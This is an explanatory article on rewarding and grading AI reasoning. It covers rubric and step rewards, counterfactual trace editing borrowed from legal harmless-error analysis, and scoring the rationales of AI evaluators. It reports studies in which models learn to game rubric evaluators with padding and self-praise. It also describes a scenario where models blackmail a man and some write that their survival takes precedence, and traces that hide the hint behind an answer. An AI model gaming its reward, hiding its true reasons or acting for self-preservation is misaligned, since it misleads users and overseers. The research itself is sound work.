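Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to do about an aching back. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises staying active | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 8 | 8 | 0 |
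| Explains how long the pain is likely to last | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Suggests using heat | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist before taking any painkiller | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 10 |
| Score (out of 25 positive points) | | 48% | 40% |

Answer A wins even though it could put the patient in hospital. If a gate capped every answer containing dangerous advice at 20%, A would drop to 20% and B would win. A penalty of 15 points would also make B win here, but with a longer rubric, an answer could make up for the penalty by meeting more criteria, which a gate would prevent. The old patient management problems in medical exams had the same weakness as the penalty.

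For the written questions on back pain, Zhang and colleagues capped the score of any answer with a serious error, meaning one that could kill the patient or cause permanent loss of function. An answer with nine accurate recommendations out of ten would normally get 4 out of 5, but no more than 2 if the tenth was a serious error. A second serious error reduced the score to 1. They were more lenient on the two cases that combined scans with a history, where an answer with one serious error could score 3.

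### Rewards for answers, steps and whole rubrics

Developers can calculate the reward for an answer in three main ways:

- Outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 if not.
- Step reward = number of correct steps ÷ total number of steps.
- Rubric reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues count a negative criterion as met if the answer avoids the fault. Answer A would then earn 20 of 33 points (61%) and Answer B 18 of 33 (55%). The scores are higher than under HealthBench's formula, but A still scores higher than B.

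Many recent studies use a training method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training compares them:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model writes four solutions to a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer. The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the solutions with the right answer have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely. Every word in a solution gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a wrong step in a solution with the right answer as much as the correct steps around it.

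In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had an AI evaluator check each step of about 1,000 solutions by a small Qwen model. Half of the 388 solutions with the right answer contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all steps in those 388 solutions were wrong. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and outcome training would have discouraged them along with the mistakes.

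### What happens when developers reward steps

Researchers have compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps since at least 2022. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report that Uesato and colleagues (2022) studied mathematical word problems and found that training on final answers needed less labelled data but often produced unreliable reasoning, while feedback on steps substantially reduced reasoning errors. Lightman and colleagues (2023) also studied step-by-step feedback, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, partly because such methods needed people to label many steps, which AI evaluators now often do.

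Palandye and colleagues compared different mixtures of the two rewards. They trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on school-level word problems. A program gave credit for each step that matched a calculation in the reference solution. They tested final answers on 1,319 problems and, for 45 of them, also assessed whether the reasoning was logically well formed.

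| Reward | Right answers | Well-formed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

The steps-only model got the most right answers but had the worst reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, step rewards made the steps more valid, but its results show the opposite. The steps-only model's solutions were about six steps longer than the reference solutions, sometimes repeated themselves, and often contained contradictions. The reward was supposed to increase the share of steps that matched the reference, but on the 45 problems that share was 64%, compared with 77% after outcome training.

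The mixture with 90% of the weight on steps looks like the best compromise, but Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once, and the difference between 22% and 40% is eight problems. The results are too weak to use for choosing exact weights, though they do give good reason to check the reasoning after training on steps.

In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) report another problem with step rewards. When the penalty for wrong steps was too large, their models wrote longer solutions full of easy, correct steps and got fewer final answers right. Olympiad markers avoid encouraging this by giving no marks for busy work. Xie, Shi and colleagues instead gave more weight to the answer, so that the model had a reason to reason well but never at the expense of the answer. In a solution with the right answer, correct steps earned +2 and wrong steps +1, while every step in a solution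 with the wrong answer earned less than +1.

Step-wise rubrics combine step rewards with a list of criteria for each problem. To write them, Xie, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each problem several times and compare its right and wrong solutions. One problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations gives

xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12,

so the answer is 10. The rubric recommends three steps: multiplying the equations, expanding the product and subtracting 2. It also warns against forgetting the 2 and gives a bonus for never solving for x or y separately.

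The three recommended steps share 0.8 points, so each is worth about 0.27. An answer loses 1 point for forgetting the 2 and gains 1 for the bonus. An AI evaluator decides which criteria apply and which step each one belongs to. Training then compares each step's points with those for the same-numbered step in the model's other attempts, and changes only that step's advantage. The outcome reward is added separately.

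An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3% on six mathematics tests after the best outcome-only training, 69.0% with a rubric reward for the whole solution and 72.5% with step-wise rubrics. On 30 competition problems from 2025, the step-wise model solved 14, all with correct steps. The whole-solution model solved 12 of the 29 that could be checked, and two of those solutions contained a wrong step. The sample is too small to show that step-wise training eliminates bad reasoning behind right answers.

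The method depends on the evaluator, so Xie, Zhao and colleagues tested it. The evaluator agreed with two of the researchers on 89.3% of 664 rubric items (kappa 0.76), and 80.7% of the time on which step an item belonged to. When it graded the same ten solutions ten times each, its verdicts on the criteria matched 98.3% of the time. This consistency is only limited reassurance, because an evaluator that always accepts the same bad argument is also perfectly consistent. A consistent mistake may even be easier for a model to exploit than a random one.

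### Higher scores for worse answers

Students can exploit a competition rubric by looking for easy points, but they have only a few hours and usually can't see the marking scheme. A model in training makes thousands of attempts and gets a score for each one.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong AI evaluator. Three leading AI models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit and calculated how much of that credit all three checkers rejected.

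During training, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science with the weak evaluator. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Evaluators made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied what it should have stated, or made a related point instead of the required one.

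A better evaluator did not solve the whole problem. Even after training with the strong one, the three checkers disagreed with themselves depending on whether they used the medical rubric. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
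|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in average length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this, because 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. A model can earn more points by adding material, but each extra claim could be wrong.

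HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, giving 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. The overall rating fell much less on its questions, from 4.64 to 4.41. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the questions were different too. Even without the rubric, the checkers had instructions to look for false claims and padding, so their ratings still relied on some criteria. Human experts did not compare the answers, and some patients might prefer the longer ones.

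*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers planted known biases in the reward for a model with 4 billion parameters, adding 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had a certain feature. When the bias favoured self-praise, the model learned to praise its own answers and became worse at giving medical advice. It scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the bias, and 36.1 after training with it.

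The model exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and task, but never discovered the bonus in the other two. It usually exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature already appeared more often in good answers. In one task, for example, it started to exploit a preference for certain words after about 116 training steps and a preference for self-praise after about 478.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues also blame whole-solution rubrics for "looping", in which a model keeps repeating or rechecking its work. They report looping in 48.1% of solutions after whole-solution training and 26.5% after step-wise training. But the untrained model looped in 56.8%, so the whole-solution rubric did not make looping more common. It did raise the average number of self-correcting phrases per solution from 0.9 to 25.4, compared with 14.8 for step-wise rubrics.

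### Making rubrics harder to exploit

A stronger evaluator is the obvious remedy, but it costs more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a cheap evaluator for training and a stronger one, about 20 times as expensive, for occasional checks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on the hardest HealthBench questions. The stronger evaluator's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the cheap evaluator's score kept rising and reached 72%. By the end of training on science questions, the model was relying on repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the maximum length.

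Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each training step. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary is then no longer rewarded for good organisation every time. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

Ignoring about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger evaluator gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The benefit varied with the model's size, and the smallest model gained nothing in medicine. Ignoring 60% of the criteria made the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse than ordinary training did. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated answers also made it slightly worse, perhaps because this concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

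Randomly leaving out criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria cover almost the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and randomly leaving out whole groups, which improved the results further.

Random dropping mostly slows the decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training. In medicine, the two methods had almost equal peaks, 31.5% and 31.2%. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would therefore have had a medical model that scored higher than the late average with random dropping, but would have needed the expensive evaluator to find the peak.

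Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper way to find the point where training stops improving the model's answers. They show the model the rubric, let it write an answer, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising, training is no longer bringing the model's ordinary answers closer to the ones it writes with the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the three checkers' scores.

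Developers can also improve the rubric itself. Some add criteria that penalise known tricks, though someone must first discover each trick and write a criterion for it. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing a rubric's defects before training begins. This method could be combined with random dropping.

### What small models can show

The models in these training experiments had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are probably much larger. Size made little difference to one result in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the weak evaluator. When they repeated it on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credit that the checkers rejected rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had before.

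The benefits of step-wise rubrics depended more on model size. On the 2025 competition problems, their advantage over whole-solution rubrics was 5.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model but 0.8 for the 32-billion one. On another set of olympiad problems, the advantage was larger for the bigger model, at 7.4 points compared with 5.6. These results are not enough to predict how much a frontier model would gain.

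Several of the studies also trained each version only once, so a difference of one or two points could be due to chance. Most used a stronger AI model to judge which answers were better, and that model may make the same mistakes as the evaluator used in training.

Larger models might exploit a rubric faster. Wang, Hao and colleagues found that their model was slow to exploit a preference for a particular layout. When they asked it to write in that layout, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other favoured features. A more capable model would probably find the layout easy.

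## Running the case again without the error

Someone who finds a bad step in reasoning still has to work out whether it affected the result. Appeal judges do this by imagining the trial without the error. A more direct test is to repeat the decision without the error and compare the results. Nobody can hold the same trial twice, but researchers can describe it to new jurors, and they can restart an AI model from any point in its reasoning.

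### Mock jurors and real cases

Winkelman, Yokum and colleagues tried this on three real cases in *An Empirical Method for Harmless Error*. They recruited 489 mock jurors and randomly assigned each one to read a written trial summary with or without the error. The jurors did not know the purpose of the study or how the first trial had ended, so they had no verdict to defend.

In *Chapman*, one of the cases, the prosecutor invited the jury to treat the defendants' silence as a sign of guilt. *Measuring Fairness* (Edwards, 2026) reports that 60% of the mock jurors voted guilty when the summary included those comments and 53% when it did not. The corresponding figures were 68% and 66% for *Lee v. Smeal*, a Pennsylvania murder case in which the prosecutor's closing speech had improperly used a co-defendant's incriminating statements. The gap was wider in *Chapman*, where the Supreme Court reversed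 the convictions, than in *Lee*, where a federal appeal court let the conviction stand. Winkelman and colleagues found that their results across all three cases corresponded closely to the judges' assessments.

The samples were too small to prove much. *Chapman* had 198 mock jurors and *Lee* had 139. If half the jurors in each experiment read each version, the margins of error are about 14 and 16 percentage points, so neither experiment shows that the error changed any votes. Narrowing the margin in *Chapman* to 7 points would take about 770 people.

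### From votes to verdicts

The mock jurors also voted alone, whereas real jurors have to agree on a verdict. Edwards (2024), in *A Scientific Framework for Analyzing the Harmfulness of Trial Errors*, therefore defines harm in terms of the whole jury:

harm = chance of conviction with the error − chance of conviction without it

The first chance is not 100%, even though the real jury convicted, because another jury might have acquitted on the same evidence.

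To estimate these chances, Edwards calculates how many guilty votes a jury is likely to start with, then uses a model of deliberation to predict the verdict. If the share of potential jurors who favour conviction rises from 53% to 60%, the chance that a randomly chosen jury of twelve starts with at least eight guilty votes rises from 26% to 44%. In the model, a jury that starts with seven guilty votes is about as likely to convict as not, and additional guilty votes make conviction more likely.

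The table includes two coerced confession cases that Edwards tested with larger samples. One is *Fulminante*. In the other, Texas police tricked Bobby Ray Hopkins into confessing to two murders, but there was also strong physical evidence against him.

| Case | Guilty votes with the error | Guilty votes without it | Change in chance of conviction | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chapman* | 60% | 53% | +15.6 points | Reversed |
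| *Lee* | 68% | 66% | +4.0 points | Upheld |
| *Fulminante* | 46.3% | 41.4% | +8.6 points | Reversed |
| *Hopkins* | 85.8% | 88.3% | −1.0 point | Upheld |

The confession may even have helped Hopkins slightly. One survey respondent reasoned that police who would coerce a suspect might also mishandle DNA samples.

### How much harm is too much

Edwards suggests that courts should tolerate an increase of up to 10 percentage points in the chance of conviction. Edwards reasons that judges and scholars generally take proof beyond a reasonable doubt to mean at least 90% certainty, which leaves room for 10% doubt. The connection is loose because a 10% doubt about whether someone committed a crime is different from a 10-point rise in the chance that a jury convicts them. But courts using the method would need some limit, and stating a number at least lets people argue about the limit separately from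 the size of the effect.

The outcome then depends on the margin of error and on who has the burden of proof. If the prosecution has to prove that an error was harmless, the whole range of plausible effects must be at or below 10 points, and if the prisoner has to prove harm, it must all be above 10. If the range crosses 10, whoever has the burden of proof loses. In *Fulminante* the estimate was 8.6 points, give or take 7.3, so the effect could have been as high as 15.9 and the state would lose. Edwards accepts that a larger sample might have shown the error to be harmless.

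The method gives the same result as the courts in all four cases, but this is weaker support than it seems. Its results for *Chapman* and *Lee* were inconclusive, so the burden of proof decided them. With the burdens reversed, the method would have given the opposite result to the court in both cases. Agreement with judges is also an odd test of a method meant to improve on their guesses. Edwards cites a classic study of 3,567 American trials in which, leaving out hung juries, the judge and jury agreed only 78% of the time. In 19% of trials the judge would have convicted someone the jury acquitted, and in only 3% would the judge have acquitted someone the jury convicted.

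Other objections concern the mock trial itself. A remark that takes up one line of a short summary may stand out more than it did in a long trial. Mock jurors also know that their votes won't send anyone to prison, and *Jurors of the Absurd?* (Bornstein and McCabe, 2005) examines this difference. These problems affect both versions of the case, so they should distort the gap between the two conviction rates less than they distort the rates themselves, but they may not cancel out completely.

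Researchers also have to decide what would have happened without the error. David Washington received a death sentence in Florida after his lawyer failed to call character witnesses. Their testimony would have allowed prosecutors to respond with evidence of bad character, so Edwards included both in the error-free version. The estimated chance of a death sentence was 1.1 points higher in that version than in the original.

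### Editing a reasoning trace

The same test is easier to control with an AI model, which can restart from the same point many times without remembering earlier attempts. Lanham and colleagues edited reasoning traces in 2023. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with a statement that contradicts it, then has the model write everything after that step again.

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and diagnoses pneumonia, but its trace gives the patient's temperature as 39.8 °C when the notes say 38.9 °C. A tester cuts off the trace just after this mistake and lets the model finish it 200 times. The tester then corrects the temperature and lets the model finish the trace another 200 times. The model diagnoses pneumonia 184 times (92%) with the mistake and 172 times (86%) without it. The first set of runs is necessary because the model's answers vary by chance, and 16 of those 200 runs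 ended in a different diagnosis even though the tester had not changed the trace.

The difference is 6 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 200 + 0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 200) = 0.061, or 6.1 points.

The true effect could therefore be anything from about zero to 12 points. With 2,000 runs of each version and the same percentages, the range would narrow to 4 to 8 points. The tester could then say that the mistake made pneumonia a slightly more likely answer, but the model would usually have given it anyway.

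### Most edits leave the answer unchanged

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic. They took reasoning traces that led to correct answers, changed them in seven ways at five points, and generated eight continuations each time. A model passed if at least five of the eight reached the right answer. When the change came 30% of the way through, the smallest model passed 65.3% of the time, one with 8 billion parameters 94.0%, and QwQ-32B 99.3%.

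In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the number is N, then 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem.

In such a case the answer stays the same because the model repaired the damage, which it could not have done if it had ignored the text. A tester who counted only final answers would miss this. Recovery can also take much more reasoning. Inserting an unrelated encyclopedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning trace by more than 50% on average in every model.

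Rewording the trace without changing its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting false statements did. The rewording removed expressions of doubt, and about 8% of the sentences the models wrote next expressed doubt, compared with 15% in unedited traces.

These recovery rates are probably higher than they would be on harder problems, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved. They also planted the errors in correct traces, and a model may find it harder to notice its own mistake, since whatever caused the mistake may also lead the model to accept it.

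### What an unchanged answer means

If correcting the temperature did not change the diagnosis, the mistake may have been harmless because other steps, such as one about the chest X-ray, were enough to support pneumonia. Or the model may have reached the diagnosis as soon as it read the notes, and the written steps may have had little effect on it. Researchers call a trace unfaithful when it leaves out or misstates what led to the answer.

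*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) supports the first explanation. Changing or deleting a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, apparently because the model could recover the answer from other steps. The experiment by Puduppully and colleagues fits the second explanation, since a model trained on partly scrambled traces was about as accurate as one trained on clean traces.

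A tester can tell the two apart by also removing the other supporting steps. If the model diagnoses pneumonia less often once the X-ray step is gone too, the written reasoning matters and the wrong temperature was harmless. If it still diagnoses pneumonia with no trace at all, it did not need the written steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* uses a related test that deletes everything except a few chosen steps. Yet a model that doesn't need its trace may still use it when it is available. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes a test that alters the model's parameters, rather than the text, to disturb the computation behind a step, and measures how much the model's confidence in the answer changes.

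Any of the text-based tests can mislead if the edits are clumsy. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested models in a fictional scenario where they could blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. Inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at the same point worked much better, and some eliminated the blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit. They may also detect that someone has edited a trace, which *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) investigates by asking them to find the altered step.

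Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning may not remove the idea, because the model can write it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept generating new continuations until the idea stayed out of the reasoning.

### Stated reasons and hidden causes

Macar and colleagues used this method to check whether four models blackmailed the man for the reasons they gave. Some traces included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing these statements barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, so a reader of the traces could easily have mistaken self-preservation for the motive. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect, which is less surprising because a plan is so close to the act.

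A trace can also influence the answer without showing where that influence came from. In another experiment, a model with 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions that each included a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option B. For each of 40 questions, Macar and colleagues chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the opening sentences of that trace, and let it finish 100 times.

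The more of the old trace Macar and colleagues supplied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The written steps helped produce the answer, but they did not show why the model reasoned that way. Editing the steps alone would not have exposed the hint. The tester has to remove the suspected cause from the question, which requires knowing what to suspect. Because the researchers deliberately chose cases where the hint worked and the trace didn't mention it, the experiment doesn't show how common such cases are.

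Examiners face a weaker form of this problem when they test people. An experienced doctor may recognise pneumonia at once and then write down textbook reasons for it. The examiner can't make the doctor forget the case and try it 200 more times, but can change one fact, for example by asking what the doctor would do if the X-ray were clear. Someone who has memorised an explanation may struggle to adapt it. The problem matters less to olympiad markers, because a valid proof earns marks even if the contestant guessed the answer first and worked out the argument afterwards.

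## Grading the reasons given by AI evaluators

An AI evaluator that compares two responses usually writes a rationale before it names the better one. Developers often check only whether it picked the response that people preferred. Grading the rationale as well can show when an evaluator chose the right response for bad reasons.

### Right verdicts without good reasons

An evaluator that relies on a surface cue can do better than chance. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria, including relevance and truthfulness. When people had a preference, they chose the response labelled A 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety. On those judgments, an evaluator that always chose A would have agreed with people more than half the time without reading the responses.

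People could choose A, B or a tie. A rule that always gave the most common human label was right 66.0% of the time, and the best of twelve AI evaluators, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time. Gemini was still far more useful than the rule, scoring 49.4 against the rule's 28.3 on a measure that gives equal weight to A, B and ties. But ten of the twelve evaluators favoured longer responses more often than people did, and several favoured responses from their own model family.

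Swapping the order of the two responses exposes verdicts that depend on that order. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written reasons. The model picked the preferred response 63.9% of the time in the original order, but only 45.2% of the time in both orders. About 29% of its right verdicts were no longer right after the swap. A swap can't detect a preference for length, because the longer response is still longer afterwards.

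Wang, Wang and colleagues put the rate of flawed critiques behind right verdicts at 20% to 30%, but some results were higher. The rate was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters.

These percentages are shares of the right verdicts only. Gemini was right on about 82% of HelpSteer3 comparisons. In 1,000 comparisons, it would give about 820 right verdicts, and about 214 of those, or 21% of all its verdicts, would have flawed critiques. When a verdict was wrong, the critique was almost always flawed too.

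In one example, an evaluator and a human both preferred answer A to answer B on a question about the French Revolution, but the evaluator's critique was too different from the human's to pass. The evaluator said that both answers were accurate and preferred A for its structure, whereas the human preferred A because B contained historical errors.

To test this way of grading critiques, the researchers labelled 49 of them by hand. Gemini agreed with 45 of the labels when it compared each critique's main points with those of the human critique, but with only 36 when it couldn't see the human critique. The sample is small, and in the main comparison Gemini graded its own critiques as well as other models'.

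### How MetaJudge scores a rationale

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaJudge, which measures how many of a person's reasons an evaluator also gives. The researchers took 250 HelpSteer3 comparisons from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and technology, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the human feedback into single points, merged duplicates and removed vague remarks. Each comparison had three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

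The evaluator lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, with the most important first, and then gives its verdict. Another AI model scores how fully the list covers each human reason, from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully covered). Each of the evaluator's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit several times. MetaJudge uses the set of matches with the highest total:

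rationale consistency = average of (total match score ÷ number of human reasons)

In one comparison, a user wanted adverts for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The request included the words "count limit 100". The human expert preferred Response B and gave four reasons:

- Response A never mentions the name Tips.
- Response A uses hashtags, which are unsuitable for adverts.
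- Response A's adverts are longer than 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The last reason counts against B, the response the expert preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 also chose B, so outcome grading would give both models full marks. The smaller model, o3-mini, gave as its reasons that B labelled its adverts as under 100 characters, used emoji and separated the options clearly. It never checked the length, and it matched none of the expert's reasons, so it scored 0 ÷ 4 = 0. The reasons o3 gave included that A broke the limit and omitted the name, and that B left out the "in advance" wording. It scored 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

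Across the whole test, too, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but scored much lower on rationale consistency. The best of the 19 models, which are no longer the newest, reached only about 0.4 on that measure.

The scores hardly changed when a different AI model did the matching. The ranking of the evaluators was also similar (a correlation of 0.85) on 207 creative-writing comparisons annotated by other people. The measure is therefore fairly stable, though two AI models could agree on a match that a person would reject.

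### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

Wang, Liu and colleagues also used the human reasons to train evaluators:

reward = rationale score × outcome score

The outcome score, which is 1 or 0, is multiplied by the score for the reasons, so the model gets no reward for a right verdict with no matching reasons or for excellent reasons with a wrong verdict. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own rationale.

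The rationale score used in training also depends on the order of the reasons. Suppose a person gave four reasons and an evaluator lists three, two of which match. If the matches come first and second, the score is (1/1 + 2/2) ÷ 4 = 0.50. If they come second and third, it is (1/2 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 0.29. This encourages the evaluator to put the important reasons first. But adding reasons to the end of the list can raise the score and never lowers it, so the formula doesn't discourage long lists.

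Wang, Wang and colleagues found that models exploit this kind of weakness. When they rewarded an evaluator for the share of human reviewers' points it covered, it wrote far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse. When they switched to a score that also penalised points with no human match, the evaluator eventually learned to repeat the same critique.

The paper's own reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the critique is close enough to the human's. The table compares this reward with the product, using two invented evaluators that are each right 80% of the time. The rationale scores are averages over the right verdicts. To calculate the bonus, the table treats these scores as the share of critiques that earn it and sets the bonus at its maximum of 1.

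| | Careful evaluator | Superficial evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 80% | 80% |
| Rationale score | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Average reward for the verdict alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average reward with the product | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Average reward with the bonus | 1.40 | 0.96 |

The product gives the careful evaluator almost four times as much credit as the superficial one, while the bonus gives it about one and a half times as much. But the bonus is safer when the list of human reasons is incomplete, because an evaluator that reaches the right verdict for a good but unlisted reason still gets credit for the verdict.

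Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the product on RM-Bench, which checks whether an evaluator notices subtle differences and ignores style, and on JudgeBench, which has difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
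| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The gains were uneven. The larger model's score on JudgeBench's code questions rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, but its mathematics score stayed at 82.1%.

Training on verdicts alone also made the evaluator's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, whereas training on the product raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% after training on verdicts alone. On creative writing, training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.24 to 0.17, while training on the product barely improved it, to 0.25.

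*SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of AI evaluators that listen to speech, found that rewarding only the verdict could make the evaluators' rationales cite more specific and accurate evidence from the recording. But persuasive rationales could still support wrong verdicts.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call it "deceptive alignment" when an evaluator is right for the wrong reasons. But in AI safety the phrase usually describes a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. MetaJudge doesn't test a model's goals or intentions. In the example about adverts, o3-mini was careless, but nothing suggests that it was trying to mislead anyone.

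### What a match with human reasons can miss

A rationale consistency of 0.4 means that an evaluator covered about 40% of what the human reviewers wrote down, not that 60% of its reasons were bad. An evaluator limited to five reasons can score at most 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71, when the human reviewers made seven points.

The human list may also be incomplete or wrong. GPT-5's instructions were to keep only faults and drop any point on which the reviewers' comments conflicted, so a valid reason for praising a response may match nothing on the list. In the advert example, the user didn't say whether "count limit 100" meant characters or words. Response A's adverts are all far shorter than 100 words, so an evaluator that counted words would correctly find no violation and lose credit for it.

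A valid reason that no reviewer thought of gets no credit. Because the verdict score is multiplied by the reasons score, a right verdict supported only by new reasons gets the same reward as a wrong verdict, and training discourages it. An olympiad would make the same mistake if it gave no marks for a correct proof that was missing from its marking scheme.

Sun and colleagues check the rationale directly, so they don't need human reasons. Their method, DeCert, gives it three scores between 0 and 1. Soundness measures whether the evidence and inferences hold up, coverage measures whether the rationale deals with the important issues, and support measures whether the verified points justify the verdict.

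rationale quality = (soundness × coverage × support)^(1/3)

A rationale with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63, so two good scores don't mask a serious weakness. DeCert always ranks a right verdict above a wrong one and uses rationale quality to choose between verdicts that are equally right. This penalizes an evaluator with an unusual argument less than the product does.

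After training with DeCert, the Llama evaluator was right in both orders 60.0% of the time, up from 45.2%. DeCert also brought rationales closer to the human reasons on MetaJudge's test data, even though the training had not used those reasons. But DeCert relies on an AI model to list the important issues, so an evaluator gets no credit for noticing an issue that model missed.

Neither method shows that the stated reasons led to the verdict. An evaluator could choose a response because it is longer, then find the same faults in the other one that a person would. Mikhailov and colleagues found that evaluators could write rationales that fitted their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts. Asking for a rationale did not consistently improve the verdicts.

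Sun and colleagues therefore edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, much as other researchers edit reasoning traces. The Llama evaluator's rationales reflected the change 64.5% of the time before training and 88.9% afterwards. This is good evidence that the rationales depend on the content of the responses, but the researchers accept that it doesn't show how the model decides. A more informative test would be to repair the fault that a rationale cites and see whether the verdict changes.

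### When evaluators read a reasoning trace

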